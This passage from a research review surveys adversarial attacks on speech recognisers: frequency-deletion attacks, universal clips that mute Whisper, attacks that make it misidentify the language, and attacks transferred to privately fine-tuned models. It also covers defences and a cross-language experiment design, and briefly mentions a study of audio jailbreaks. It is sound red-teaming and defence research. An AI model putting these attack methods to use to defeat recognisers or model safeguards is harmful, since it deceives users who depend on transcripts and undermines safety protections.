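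The listeners also had an easier task than the recognisers in the main test. They could use the rest of the conversation to guess an unclear passage, while the recognisers got isolated words.

### Weaker results in later tests

In later experiments on sentences, the attack had little effect unless the distortion was heavy. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, tested three English recognisers on 100 short audiobook recordings each. The table gives word error rates (%) at three signal-to-noise ratios, which correspond to removing at most about 0.3%, 3% and 10% of the signal's energy. The last column is for projected gradient descent.

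| English recogniser | Unaltered | Kenansville, 25 dB | Kenansville, 15 dB | Kenansville, 10 dB | Gradient attack, 25 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.37 | 7.33 | 20.95 | 49.85 | 95 |
| LSTM with language model | 4.23 | 5.26 | 19.92 | 49.33 | 100 |
| Transformer with language model | 3.10 | 4.02 | 13.73 | 40.66 | 102 |

(LSTM and Transformer are two types of neural network. A language model helps the recogniser choose likely word sequences.)

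At 25 dB, Kenansville adds at most two errors per hundred words, while the gradient attack leaves the transcript useless. Pizarro and colleagues consider only the 10 dB version a real threat and note that listeners can easily hear the noise in all the untargeted attacks they tested.

Olivier and Raj (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, which tested seven recognisers on English audiobooks. Above 20 dB the attack did not raise the word error rate significantly, and below 20 dB people could easily hear the noise. As a rule of thumb, they treat 20 dB as the limit of acceptable noise and 30 to 40 dB as imperceptible. The two studies are not fully independent, because Pizarro and colleagues used Olivier and Raj's attack software and both studies took their English speech from the same audiobook collection.

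Part of the gap between these results and the 85% in the original paper probably comes from the test material. A recogniser given a single word has no context to help identify it, and one wrong word counts as a complete success for the attack. Olivier and Raj suggest another reason. The original recordings behind the published Kenansville examples sounded worse than their audiobooks, so the attack may work best on speech that is already hard to recognise.

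Wang, Sun and Li (2023), in *Compensating Removed Frequency Components*, provide some evidence that an attack does proportionally more damage where the recogniser is less accurate, though the difference was clear for one version of their attack and small for the other. On unaltered speech, DeepSpeech got 21.7% of words wrong on TIMIT and 48.7% on VCTK, a collection of English in many accents. Processing the speech in short pieces, about the length of one speech sound, raised the error rate by 38 percentage points on TIMIT and 41 on VCTK. As a share of the words that were correct before the attack, the loss was 49% on TIMIT and 80% on VCTK (ignoring insertions). With longer pieces, about the length of a word, the shares were much closer, at 74% and 78%.

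Wang and colleagues' attack raised the error rate on TIMIT far more than the 25 dB version in the table did, to 59.7% with short pieces and 79.4% with longer ones. But they removed a fixed, large share of the components from every piece instead of searching for the smallest removal that worked, so many of their recordings were probably more distorted than necessary.

All these experiments used fairly old recognisers. DeepSpeech dates from the 2010s, and the others were trained on much smaller and more uniform collections of speech than Whisper was. Whisper's resistance to ordinary noise doesn't show how it would respond to this attack, because the attack removes sound instead of adding it.

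### Undoing the attack with noise

In 2022 Abdullah and colleagues found that adding faint random noise to the altered recording before transcribing it is a simple countermeasure. In the five-component example, the attack sets the two weakest components to zero. Noise with a magnitude of about 1 at every frequency makes them nonzero again but hardly changes the component with magnitude 10.

They tested this on about 560 recordings of English letters, digits and words, using recognisers from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Wit. Without the countermeasure, Kenansville made Google's recogniser fail on more than 90% of recordings before the distortion reached the GSM ceiling. With added noise, it failed on about 50%. The results were similar for Microsoft and IBM, but not for Wit.

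Abdullah and colleagues used a strict test. They made 230 noisy versions of each altered recording and counted the attack as successful only if the recogniser returned no text for any of them. This is reasonable if an opponent can keep guessing until one answer works, but someone transcribing a conversation would get up to 230 different transcripts and have to work out which was right.

Wang and colleagues ran a more realistic test, with one noise level chosen to suit the amount removed. They measured what share of the errors caused by the attack the noise undid. With $c$ and $a$ again as the clean and attacked error rates, and $p$ as the rate after adding noise, the share is

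$$\frac{a-p}{a-c}$$

The table shows their word error rates for DeepSpeech, in per cent.

| Recordings | Length of pieces | Unaltered | Attacked | Attacked, with noise added | Attack errors undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | one speech sound | 21.7 | 59.7 | 32.2 | 72 |
| TIMIT | one word | 21.7 | 79.4 | 57.0 | 39 |
| VCTK | one speech sound | 48.7 | 89.7 | 64.1 | 62 |
| VCTK | one word | 48.7 | 88.5 | 71.4 | 43 |

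Adding noise undoes a lot of the damage, but in the two word-length tests most of the damage remains. The noise must be loud enough to fill the gaps without drowning out the speech. Wang and colleagues estimate the right level by counting components that are almost zero. Natural speech has few of these, so the same count also shows that someone has altered the recording. A second step reconstructs each missing component from its neighbours in frequency. On VCTK with short pieces, the full system undid 79.5% of the errors, compared with 62.4% for noise alone, but on TIMIT it was only slightly better than noise alone.

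An attacker could try to confuse this defence by repeatedly changing how much to remove. When Wang and colleagues simulated this with very short pieces, the defence still undid 82% of the added character errors. The attack was also weak without the defence, raising the character error rate only from 10.7% to 16.9%. Longer pieces made the attack stronger but gave the attacker fewer chances to vary the amount removed.

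Random noise undoes between 39% and 72% of the errors, even though it contains no information about what the speaker said. Much of the damage must therefore come from the gaps left by the deleted frequencies, and not only from the loss of faint components that people ignore but which, the 2019 paper argues, recognisers have learned to depend on. Abdullah and colleagues point out that completely empty frequencies do not occur in natural sound, so recognisers don't encounter them in training. Many recognisers also convert energies to a logarithmic scale, on which a drop from 1 to 0.001 is as large as a drop from 100 to 0.1. This probably magnifies the effect of deleting something faint.

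The errors that remain after the countermeasures are mostly in consonants. Wang and colleagues checked the mistakes by hand and found consonant errors in 74% of the wrong transcripts of attacked speech and vowel errors in 68%. After their full defence, the figures were 64% and 23%. Vowels are loud and long, so the defence has more of each one left to work with. This is compatible with the 2019 finding that vowels are the most sensitive sounds, because that experiment altered one sound at a time, while Wang and colleagues altered the whole recording.

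Other defences have had mixed results. One detector compares the transcript of the first half of a recording with the matching part of the full transcript, because gradient attacks tend to make the two disagree. Its inventors reported a score of 0.936 for the attacks they tested, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* measured only 0.527 for Kenansville. Pizarro and colleagues had more success with detectors that measure how uncertain the recogniser is about its output. These averaged about 0.90 and 0.92 over seven recognisers, though only against the heavily distorted 10 dB version.

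The owner of a recogniser can also train it on attacked speech. The 2019 team tried this with a small recogniser for ten keywords. It became somewhat harder to fool, but its accuracy on normal speech fell from 85% to 78.6% with the mildest training and to 37.8% with the harshest.

### Yeehaw Junction

Abdullah and colleagues were looking for a better audio CAPTCHA, a test in which a website visitor types out spoken words or digits to prove that they are not a bot. Blind people often depend on the audio version, but bots can now solve it with a speech recogniser. Kenansville seemed a good basis for a new one until added noise defeated it, so the team designed a replacement called Yeehaw Junction. It has three steps:

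1. Delete the weakest components, as Kenansville does.
2. Cap the strongest components at a maximum, so that the tallest peaks in the spectrum become flat.
3. Add noise before each trial transcription, so that the search accepts only recordings that still defeat the recogniser with noise in them.

The second step relies on how people hear vowels. The vowel in "hat" has frequency peaks at around 585 and 1,710 hertz, and listeners recognise it mainly by the peaks' positions relative to each other. Capping the peaks lowers them but leaves them in place. Random noise can't restore a capped peak, although it can refill an empty frequency.

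In the five-component example, deleting the two weakest components and capping the rest at 6 leaves 6, 6, 3, 0 and 0. The perturbation has an energy of 17.25, mostly from cutting the strongest component from 10 to 6, and the signal-to-noise ratio drops to 9.3 dB. By that measure, Yeehaw Junction distorts the signal much more than Kenansville does, so whether it is usable depends on how the result sounds to listeners.

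The search continues until the recogniser outputs nothing, because a bot can sometimes work out the answer from a wrong transcript. A bot that gets "too" can guess that the answer was 2, and if a recogniser always outputs "crown" for "two", the bot can learn that as well.

For the user study, the team recruited 201 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person transcribed three phrases of three or four words: one from Yeehaw Junction, one from Google's reCAPTCHA, and one from a version of Kenansville strong enough to withstand added noise. The score was the number of word changes needed to correct the answer.

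| Method | Mean word errors per phrase | Did Google's recogniser solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yeehaw Junction | 1.21 | No |
| reCAPTCHA | 1.50 | Yes |
| Kenansville, strengthened against noise | 3.09 | No |

With Kenansville, more than 55% of people left the answer blank because they couldn't understand the recording at all, while nobody did so for Yeehaw Junction. An attacker can make Kenansville resist noise, but only by deleting so much of the audio that people can't understand the words either.

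The advantage over reCAPTCHA is much less certain. Its p-value is about 0.03, which is significant at the 0.05 threshold Abdullah and colleagues used but not at the 0.01 threshold used in the 2019 listening study. The loss of comprehension in that earlier study would also have been significant at 0.05. Abdullah and colleagues used only four recordings from each method, so a few easy or difficult phrases could have affected the averages.

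Even at the best score, listeners got about a third of the words wrong. This may be tolerable in a CAPTCHA, where the user can ask for another, but it would be exhausting in a conversation. The study compared Yeehaw Junction with other distorted audio and not with normal speech, so it can't show how much harder the method itself makes speech to understand.

Yeehaw Junction is also vulnerable to a recogniser trained specifically against it. The team altered 72,800 recordings of letters, digits and words and trained small recognisers on them. The best one identified about 51% of single items. Its probability of solving a six-item CAPTCHA would be $0.51^6$, or about 1.8%, which is above the team's 1% threshold for a successful break. Heavier distortion cut the accuracy to 41% per item and the chance of solving all six to about 0.5%, but it reduced sound quality further.

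## Whether signal-processing attacks carry over to other languages

Kenansville needs no speech corpus, so anyone can run it on a recording in any language. The argument that it should also succeed in any language goes as follows:

1. Recognisers in all languages compute similar frequency features.
2. Listeners of any language can follow speech without its weakest components.
3. Recognisers of any language rely on those components.
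4. So an attack that needs no speech corpus works in languages that have no corpus.

If a premise fails in some language, the attack will still run, but the recogniser may transcribe the altered speech correctly, or people may no longer understand it. No published study appears to have tested Kenansville, or any similar deletion attack, in a language other than English. Markert and colleagues tried attacks on German, and Shah and colleagues on Spanish, but those attacks used gradients.

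The conclusion is also least useful for languages with no transcribed speech, although it seems most attractive there. These languages usually have no recogniser of their own, so an attacker would target a multilingual model that already gets nearly every word wrong.

### Similar features, unequal vulnerability

The claim about features is the strongest of the three, because most recognisers start from the same kind of frequency features and no step in computing them depends on the language. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* targets this early stage because it differs much less between recognisers than the neural networks do. Some recognisers, such as Meta's wav2vec 2.0 family, instead learn their own features from the waveform.

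The case that these attacks carry over is even stronger for a multilingual recogniser such as Whisper, which uses the same features and encoder for all its languages. The language token affects only the decoder, so any damage the attack does in the encoder happens before the token plays a part. The Kenansville paper found some evidence of early damage in DeepSpeech 2, an English recogniser. It compared each layer's output for original and altered recordings, and the relative change was largest in the early layers, which process the sound, and smaller in the later ones, which combine information over time.

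But recognisers with similar features can differ a lot in how much deletion they tolerate. The same researchers estimated how well attacks on English words transfer between recognisers. They calculated what share of the altered recordings made for one recogniser had at least the average distortion needed to fool another. The estimate was 87% from Google's phone-call model to DeepSpeech and 3% in the opposite direction. These figures are based on distortion levels, not counts of wrong transcripts, but they show that attacks may not succeed equally on recognisers that share a type of input, even within one language.

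### Sounds that listeners may need

The evidence on listeners comes from 61 people in the United States who heard an English phone conversation. In the published breakdown by voice, all 61 transcribed the altered female voice correctly, but only 56 did so for the altered male voice. Even within English, the result may therefore depend on the voice or the sentence.

People hold phone conversations in every language over GSM, which discards a lot of acoustic detail. This gives the premise some indirect support, but the Kenansville attack, unlike GSM, keeps parts of the signal based only on how loud they are.

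The loudness of a frequency component is a poor guide to its importance when a sound spreads its energy over many frequencies. Vowels concentrate their energy in a few strong frequencies, but fricatives such as "s" and the bursts of "t" and "k" spread theirs over a wide range. Each component of these sounds can fall below the threshold even if the sound as a whole is easy to hear.

Hindi shows why this could matter. It has four kinds of "p" and "b", which distinguish *pāl* (take care of), *phāl* (blade), *bāl* (hair) and *bhāl* (forehead). The *ph* in *phāl* differs from the *p* in *pāl* by aspiration, a short puff of breath before the vowel. Suppose the vowel has an energy of 100, shared equally by 10 components, and the puff has an energy of 1, shared equally by 100 other components. Each vowel component then has an energy of 10 and each puff component 0.01. Deleting every component with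 an energy below 0.1 removes the whole puff and leaves the vowel untouched. The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$10\log_{10}\frac{101}{1} \approx 20 \text{ dB}$$

This is the limit of what Olivier and Raj treat as acceptable noise, yet the attack has removed the sound that separates two words. In real speech, the delay before the vowel starts is also a cue to aspiration, so a listener might still hear *phāl*. English also uses aspiration to distinguish "pin" from "bin", but Hindi listeners have to tell apart four possibilities rather than two.

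In Gujarati, breathy voice can distinguish words, as in *bār*, which means "twelve" with a clear vowel and "outside" with a breathy one. The attack would tend to delete the faint noise in a breathy vowel, but it would mostly leave alone the balance among its strong low frequencies, which also differs from that of a clear vowel.

Tone should survive better than either. Listeners hear pitch from the spacing of the voice's harmonics, and the strongest harmonics remain after the attack. Yoruba and Thai tones might therefore stay clear while nearby consonants disappear. Some northern Vietnamese tones also use creaky voice, whose irregular pulses spread their energy across more frequencies, so those tones may survive less well.

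These predictions from acoustics still need listening tests. The nearest evidence is from English, where Wang and colleagues tried to undo the attack and found consonants the hardest sounds to recover. They put the point at which deletion starts to affect comprehension at 95% of components, but the threshold may be lower in a language that relies more on quiet consonants.

Deleting such a sound can also make an attack count as successful when it has changed the message instead of hiding it from the recogniser. If deletion turns *phāl* into *pāl* for both the recogniser and a native listener, the transcript correctly records what people now hear. It still raises the word error rate, and the attacker's search stops there and records a success.

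### Recognisers trained on little or noisy speech

Even in English, recognisers rely only partly on faint components, since later tests found little effect above 20 dB. Poor training data could make the attack weaker or stronger.

Noisy training audio could weaken the attack because a recogniser can't learn to depend on detail that its training recordings don't contain. Volunteers and fieldworkers often record on cheap equipment or in noisy rooms, where hiss covers the faintest parts of speech. The Kenansville researchers found that Google's phone-call model, which the company trained on noisy audio, withstood more deletion than its standard model. They also mention that discarding the weakest components in singular spectrum analysis can remove noise. Mild deletion might therefore improve the transcript of a hissy recording.

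Poor training data could also strengthen the attack, by leaving the recogniser so unsure of its words that almost any change causes an error.

Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under Noise*, tested how background noise affects recognition of Javanese and Sundanese, two related languages of Indonesia. They fine-tuned Whisper on about 60 hours of read speech in each language, then added sounds such as traffic and indoor chatter to the test recordings. They also trained versions on noisy speech. The table shows the word error rates of Whisper-large-v3 in per cent.

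| Language | Training speech | No added noise | Mild noise | Loud noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese | clean | 21.1 | 28.5 | 100.8 |
| Javanese | noisy | 22.5 | 27.1 | 115.0 |
| Sundanese | clean | 3.7 | 6.6 | 79.9 |
| Sundanese | noisy | 4.1 | 5.9 | 41.4 |

When trained on clean speech, the Javanese recogniser lost about 9% of its correctly recognised words under mild noise, and the Sundanese one lost about 3% (ignoring insertions). This fits the idea that a less accurate recogniser is easier to disturb. Training on noisy speech halved the Sundanese error rate under loud noise but did not improve the Javanese one. The same training did improve the medium-sized model in both languages, so the difference is not simply a fixed property of Javanese.

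Some of the gap between Javanese and Sundanese comes from how people typed the transcripts, so it is unclear how much comes from sound. The Javanese transcripts use accent marks and the Sundanese ones leave them out, although Sundanese spelling can use them too. In the error analysis, the Javanese recogniser made about 1,700 mistakes with these marks and the Sundanese one made four.

Basu, K J and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting ASR performance*, come a little closer to testing a deletion attack. They ran altered Hindi recordings through two recognisers specialised in Hindi. In one test, they stored each number in the waveform with fewer bits, which rounds the quietest parts to zero. Accuracy held up at 10 and 12 bits but fell sharply at 8 and below. Rounding also distorts the louder parts, so the test can't isolate the effect of losing faint sound.

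GSM coding consistently made Hindi recognition worse as well. The coding itself probably caused most of the drop in accuracy, since removing everything above 3,400 hertz without GSM coding left accuracy close to normal. Basu and colleagues, however, mainly blame the loss of high frequencies. The English study used GSM's average distortion as its ceiling, so a Hindi test with the same ceiling would have to show that Kenansville causes more errors than an ordinary GSM call.

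Basu and colleagues also lowered the sampling rate of recordings and then restored them with VoiceFixer and AudioSR, two neural networks that fill in missing frequencies so that speech sounds natural. Recognition was worse after this restoration than after simple mathematical resampling. In Hindi too, speech that sounds better to people is evidently not always easier to recognise, as the theory behind Kenansville requires. But these networks add sound, so the result doesn't show that Hindi recognisers depend on the components Kenansville deletes.

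### The same distortion in several languages

Like the Kenansville attack, ordinary distortions need no speech corpus. In *ASR Systems Under Acoustic Challenges*, Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2024) applied white noise, echo, pitch shifts and tempo changes to about 13,000 Common Voice recordings in each of English, Italian and German, and tested seven types of recogniser.

All the distortions caused errors in all three languages, but the language with the most errors depended on the recogniser. Under white noise, Whisper-large-v3 made more errors in English than in Italian or German, while the small "base" version made far more in Italian than in the other two. Each model also made the most errors in the same language on clean speech. The large model's error rates there were 11% in English and 6% in both Italian and German, and the base model's were 26% in English, 37% in Italian and 30% in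 German. A lower error rate under noise may therefore reflect higher accuracy on clean speech rather than greater resistance to noise.

Their formula adds noise of a fixed amplitude, however loud the speech is. Unless they first equalised the volume, quiet recordings got a worse signal-to-noise ratio than loud ones, and a language with more quiet recordings would seem more vulnerable.

Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, varied the signal-to-noise ratio and added real background sound from offices, cafés and traffic. They again found recognition more stable in Italian and German, and suggest that the languages' regular spelling helps. This is plausible, because a recogniser can spell an unfamiliar Italian word from its sounds more easily than an English one. If so, the effect of a distortion depends partly on the writing system, a factor missing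 from the argument for language independence.

Rouditchenko, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *mWhisper-Flamingo for Multilingual Audio-Visual Noise-Robust Speech Recognition*, covered more languages. They mixed recorded talks with babble (many people speaking at once) that was as loud as the main speaker. The table gives word error rates for the medium Whisper model without further training, and the share of correct words lost (ignoring insertions), both as percentages.

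| Language | Clean | With babble | Correct words lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.3 | 22.5 | 21 |
| Spanish | 9.5 | 49.1 | 44 |
| Italian | 11.6 | 60.3 | 55 |
| Portuguese | 13.1 | 60.9 | 55 |
| French | 15.6 | 47.7 | 38 |
| Greek | 15.7 | 61.3 | 54 |
| Russian | 20.7 | 47.5 | 34 |
| German | 21.3 | 53.1 | 40 |
| Arabic | 75.6 | 105 | not meaningful |

The same noise level harmed recognition much more in some languages than in others. Whisper lost the smallest share of its correct words in English, but among the other eight languages its error rate on clean speech was a poor predictor of the loss. That error rate was nearly twice as high in Russian as in Italian, yet Whisper lost a much smaller share of its correct words in Russian. However, the recordings come from different talks by different speakers, and Rouditchenko and colleagues made the babble from 30 speakers in the English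 collection, so the competing speech was in the same language for English and in a foreign language for the others. The results don't show whether the differences come from the languages, the recordings or Whisper's training.

Outside transcription, *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that sound effects weakened the safeguards of audio language models (chatbots that accept speech) more in some languages than in others.

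### An experiment that would decide the matter

A direct test would start by recording bilingual speakers as they read translations of the same sentences, using the same microphone in the same room to keep voices and recording quality constant between languages. English and Hindi would make a good first pair. Gujarati could be added to test breathy voice, and Yoruba to test tone.

Researchers would need several recognisers per language, which they could make by fine-tuning one model on, say, 1, 10 and 100 hours of speech. They could compare languages at similar character error rates on unattacked speech, and compare more and less accurate recognisers within each language. Training some copies on clean speech and others on noisy speech would show whether a recogniser must learn to rely on faint components of the audio for the attack to work.

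The attack should be applied to every recording at fixed signal-to-noise ratios, perhaps 30, 20, 15 and 10 dB, because a search that stops at the first error would distort each language's recordings by a different amount. White noise at the same ratios and ordinary GSM coding would serve as comparisons.

Native listeners would transcribe the same recordings, each hearing only one version of each sentence. In some sentences, the word should be impossible to guess from context, so that listeners can tell *pāl* from *phāl* only by sound. If listeners got 98% of words right in the original speech and 90% in the altered speech, as in the English study, measuring the difference to within three percentage points would take about 470 words in each version, and more in practice because one person's responses are not independent of each other.

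The main result would be the gap between the share of correct words that the recogniser loses and the share that listeners lose. If the gap is large and about the same in every language when recognisers are equally accurate on unattacked audio, the attack is, for users, language-independent. If the gap shrinks in Hindi because listeners lose the aspirated consonants too, the second premise is false for Hindi. If it shrinks only for recognisers trained on noisy speech, the training data limits the attack, which could become more effective against a recogniser trained on cleaner recordings.

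## Attacks learned from speech data and their reach across languages

Learned attacks can degrade recognition far more than deleting faint sounds does, but they require a trained model and often a set of recordings. An attacker targeting Lithuanian or Hausa may have few recordings and no good recogniser for the language.

Multilingual recognisers offer ways around this, because one network handles every language. An attacker can learn a perturbation on English and use it on other languages, or make the recogniser misidentify the language. If the target is a private recogniser built from a public model, the attacker can also develop the attack on the public model and hope that it works on the private one.

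### Perturbations learned on English

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, learned a 0.64-second clip of noise that stops Whisper from transcribing the speech that follows it. Whisper ends every transcript with a special end-of-text token, and if that token comes first, the transcript is empty. The researchers looked for the clip $u$ that makes this most likely over a whole set of recordings $x_1, \dots, x_J$:

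$$\max_{\lVert u\rVert_\infty \le 0.02}\ \prod_{j=1}^{J} P(\text{end-of-text comes first} \mid u \oplus x_j)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means joining the clip and the recording end to end. The limit of 0.02 applies to every number in the clip and keeps the clip quieter than typical speech. The recordings were about five hours of English audiobooks. The method needs no transcripts, because the desired output is the same for every recording.

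The researchers learned a separate clip for each of eight Whisper models. The clips produced an empty transcript at least 97.8% of the time on new audiobook recordings, and at least 92.4% of the time on English talks, television programmes and sentences read by volunteers.

They then played the clips before French, German, Russian and Korean speech from FLEURS, which Whisper had to translate into English rather than transcribe. The table shows the percentage of recordings for which Whisper output nothing.

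| Whisper model | French | German | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 99.9 | 94.6 | 96.8 | 94.2 |
| base | 73.1 | 70.0 | 34.1 | 7.9 |
| small | 53.4 | 59.1 | 39.2 | 65.7 |
| medium | 10.5 | 50.7 | 21.7 | 15.5 |

The attack transferred across languages almost perfectly on the tiny model and much less well on the medium one, the largest tested. Raina and colleagues also see less transfer the further a language is from English, but the evidence is thin, since only the base model shows a steady decline from French to Korean. On the small model Korean was the easiest language to mute, and on the medium model French was the hardest. A clip's success also depends partly on luck, since the researchers had to start again from a different random clip before they found one that worked well on the base model.

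The experiment changed both the language and the task, so it can't show which weakened the attack. Testing English speech under the translation setting, or French speech under the transcription setting, would have helped separate the two effects. Sentence length is an unlikely explanation. The clips tended to fail on very long English recordings, but the recordings of talks averaged 24 words, about as many as the French sentences, and the clip for the medium model muted 95.2% of those recordings.

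Counting only empty outputs may also understate the attack's effect. The base model produced some output for 92% of the Korean recordings, but its translations averaged just eight words, while English sentences in the same collection have about 22. Without the lengths of unattacked translations, it is unclear whether the clip or poor translation made the outputs so short.

A later study by Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, did test transcription. They attacked Qwen2-Audio, which combines the Whisper-large-v3 encoder with a language model of about 7 billion parameters and follows typed instructions. A 0.64-second clip never muted the model, so they used a 3.2-second one. They again trained the clip on English audiobooks, with an instruction to transcribe, then tested it on five languages from FLEURS and with other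 instructions. The table gives the percentage of recordings for which the model output nothing.

| Instruction | English | French | German | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | 100 | 92.0 | 74.0 | 93.7 | 98.4 |
| Translate into French | 100 | 92.0 | 58.7 | 88.9 | 99.8 |
| Identify the speaker's gender | 100 | 94.8 | 83.3 | 92.6 | 77.9 |

An attacker with no speech in any of the other four languages could therefore have silenced the model on most recordings in all of them. Distance from English doesn't explain why some languages were harder to mute than others. German, a close relative of English, was the hardest to mute when the model had to transcribe, while Chinese was almost as easy as English. Differences in the model's accuracy on unaltered speech could be a reason, but Ma and colleagues don't give its error rate on such speech for German or Japanese.

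Changing the instruction made no difference in English, but asking for a translation lowered the German figure by 15 points, and asking for the speaker's gender lowered the Chinese figure by 20. This is another reason not to treat Whisper's translation results as a measure of how well muting works on transcription in those languages.

All of these languages are well served by speech recognition, so it is an open question whether a clip learned on English would also mute a recogniser in Hausa or Amharic. It might, because the clip only has to end the transcript before the first word, whatever that word would have been. But a recogniser may process speech in an unfamiliar language so differently from English that the clip no longer has the same effect.

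The share of empty transcripts would be a better measure of this than word error rate, as long as researchers also check how often the recogniser outputs nothing without an attack. An empty transcript always has a word error rate of 100%, since every word is missing. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 154% in Amharic without an attack, so an attack that emptied every transcript would appear to improve its accuracy. In both studies, none of the English recordings produced an empty transcript without an attack.

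Ma and colleagues also learned clips that mute one language but not another. This requires recordings in both languages, but not many, and FLEURS has about 12 hours in each of 102 languages, including Hausa, Amharic and Pashto. One clip muted 92.6% of Chinese recordings and no English ones, although the English error rate rose from 5.6% to 14.9%. Another muted 62.1% of French recordings and 2.6% of English ones. Clips meant to mute English but not French or Chinese muted 85.4% of English recordings and had little effect on the other language.

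A clip that mutes the model for one language but not another only works if the model processes the two languages differently. In a similar experiment on the speaker's gender, the amount of text produced varied with the gender the model predicted. A recogniser that misidentifies Pashto as another language, as Whisper usually does, might therefore be hard to mute for Pashto alone.

### Making Whisper misidentify the language

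An ordinary untargeted gradient attack raises the loss for the correct transcript, so the attacker needs that transcript or a good guess at it. This is an obstacle for someone who doesn't speak the language. The attack that Olivier and Raj built against Whisper's language detector avoids it, because the attacker only has to choose a wrong language $\ell$:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}(x+\delta,\, \ell)$$

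Changing this single choice is much easier than changing a whole sentence. The attack took 30 gradient steps, compared with 200 for attacks on transcripts, and it worked at a signal-to-noise ratio of 45 dB, where the speech has almost 180 times the amplitude of the perturbation.

They tried it on the medium Whisper model with 100 Common Voice sentences in each of seven languages, using English, Tagalog and Serbian as the false languages. In Armenian and Lithuanian, which had the least training data, the word error rate passed 100%. It could reach 75% or more in Czech, Danish and Indonesian. In the best-represented languages, such as English and Italian, it rose by 16 to 60 percentage points, but the attack had no effect on English speech when English was also the false language.

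These results mix two measures, which may exaggerate how much more harmful the attack is in languages with little training data. The figures for the first five languages are final error rates, while those for English and Italian are increases. If Lithuanian had started at 45% and ended at 105%, its increase would have been 60 points, the same as the largest increase in the best-served languages.

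The model's error rates in Armenian and Lithuanian were probably high before the attack. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested the same medium model on a later edition of Common Voice and measured clean error rates of 15.3% in Polish, 22.2% in Portuguese and 38.4% in Arabic. Whisper's training data contains far less Armenian and Lithuanian than any of these, so the model's clean error rates in them were probably at least as high as in Arabic. If so, more than a third of the final error rate in both languages was there before the attack.

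The starting point doesn't explain everything, though. If the model had a clean error rate of 10% in Italian, an increase of 16 to 60 points would mean losing 18% to 67% of the correct words (ignoring insertions). In the low-resource languages, Olivier and Raj describe the attacked transcripts as a mostly nonsensical mixture of the true language and the false one, which suggests few correct words survived. The attack may therefore have removed a larger share of the correct words in Armenian and Lithuanian, even if the increase in percentage points was similar.

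A universal version of the attack gives a fairer comparison, because the paper reports the increase in error rate for every language. Olivier and Raj learned a single 30-second perturbation from only ten recordings in each of seven languages, without needing transcripts. It made the model mistake speech for Serbian and, at about 40 dB, raised the error rate by 20 to 40 points in all seven languages. By this measure, the gap between well-served and poorly served languages is modest.

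Writing systems may account for some of the Armenian result. Armenian has its own alphabet, which none of the three false languages uses. If the wrong language token makes Whisper write Armenian words in Latin letters, each counts as an error, even if a reader could recognise it from the sound. This can't explain the Lithuanian result, because Lithuanian uses the Latin alphabet.

The attack also depends on Whisper detecting the language automatically. If the user sets the language by hand, a perturbation designed only to change the detected language should do little harm. A recogniser fine-tuned for one language would normally run with that language set. Whisper already misidentifies Pashto almost every time, so the attack could cause few additional misidentifications there.

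### Private recognisers built on public models

Fine-tuning a public model is often the best way to get a usable recogniser for a language with little data, as Singh and colleagues found for Hausa. An organisation might keep its fine-tuned model private, assuming that an attacker can't compute gradients without the parameters. Nafez and colleagues tested this assumption by computing perturbations on the public model, without querying the private one, and then playing them to the private model.

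The attack carries over because the two models have similar gradients. For a small perturbation, the loss of the private model changes by approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{private}}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{private}}(x) \approx \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{private}}(x)\cdot\delta$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. If no number in the recording may change by more than $\epsilon$, the best perturbation moves each one by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. The attacker doesn't know the private gradient, so they use the public one.

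Suppose a recording has only three numbers, the public gradient is (2, −1, 0.5), the private one is (1.5, −1.2, −0.2), and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The attacker's perturbation is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), which raises the private model's loss by 0.015 + 0.012 − 0.002 = 0.025. An attacker with the private model could have raised it by 0.029, so the attack achieves 86% of the possible effect despite getting one sign wrong. Fine-tuning starts from the public parameters and usually changes them only a little, so most of the signs are likely to stay the same, especially those of the large entries. The approximation is only reliable for very small perturbations, so it explains why the attack works but not how many errors it causes.

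Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public models on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic from Common Voice. The models were two versions of Whisper, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model, and MMS, a Meta recogniser for more than 1,000 languages. At 27 dB, perturbations computed on the public models raised the average word error rate of the private, fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%.

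Background babble at 15 dB, with about four times the amplitude of the attack, raised the error rates of three of the Polish recognisers by only 3 to 10 points, so loudness does not explain the attack's effect. The attacked speech scored 0.97 out of 1 on software that estimates intelligibility, but listeners might hear a faint hiss in the pauses.

They also tried Finnish and Vietnamese, with only about 2.5 and 2.3 hours of speech for fine-tuning. The table shows word error rates in per cent for the medium Whisper model, the only one they used in all five languages. The last column covers recognisers trained with the defence the paper is named after.

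| Language | Hours of tuning speech | Public model, clean | Private model, clean | Private model, attacked | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 30 | 15.3 | 9.6 | 86.7 | 24.2 |
| Portuguese | 30 | 22.2 | 12.5 | 83.6 | 21.7 |
| Arabic | 30 | 38.4 | 24.7 | 110.0 | 36.5 |
| Finnish | 2.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 96.3 | 26.0 |
| Vietnamese | 2.3 | 27.4 | 20.7 | 94.3 | 34.6 |

The attack ruined the transcripts in every language. Some error rates are close to or above 100%, partly because Whisper can output text that nobody spoke when it fails to recognise the audio. One Portuguese sentence about a late train was transcribed as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. Such a transcript is fluent, so a reader who hasn't heard the recording might not notice the error. The wav2vec 2.0 and MMS recognisers instead tended to break words into misspelt fragments.

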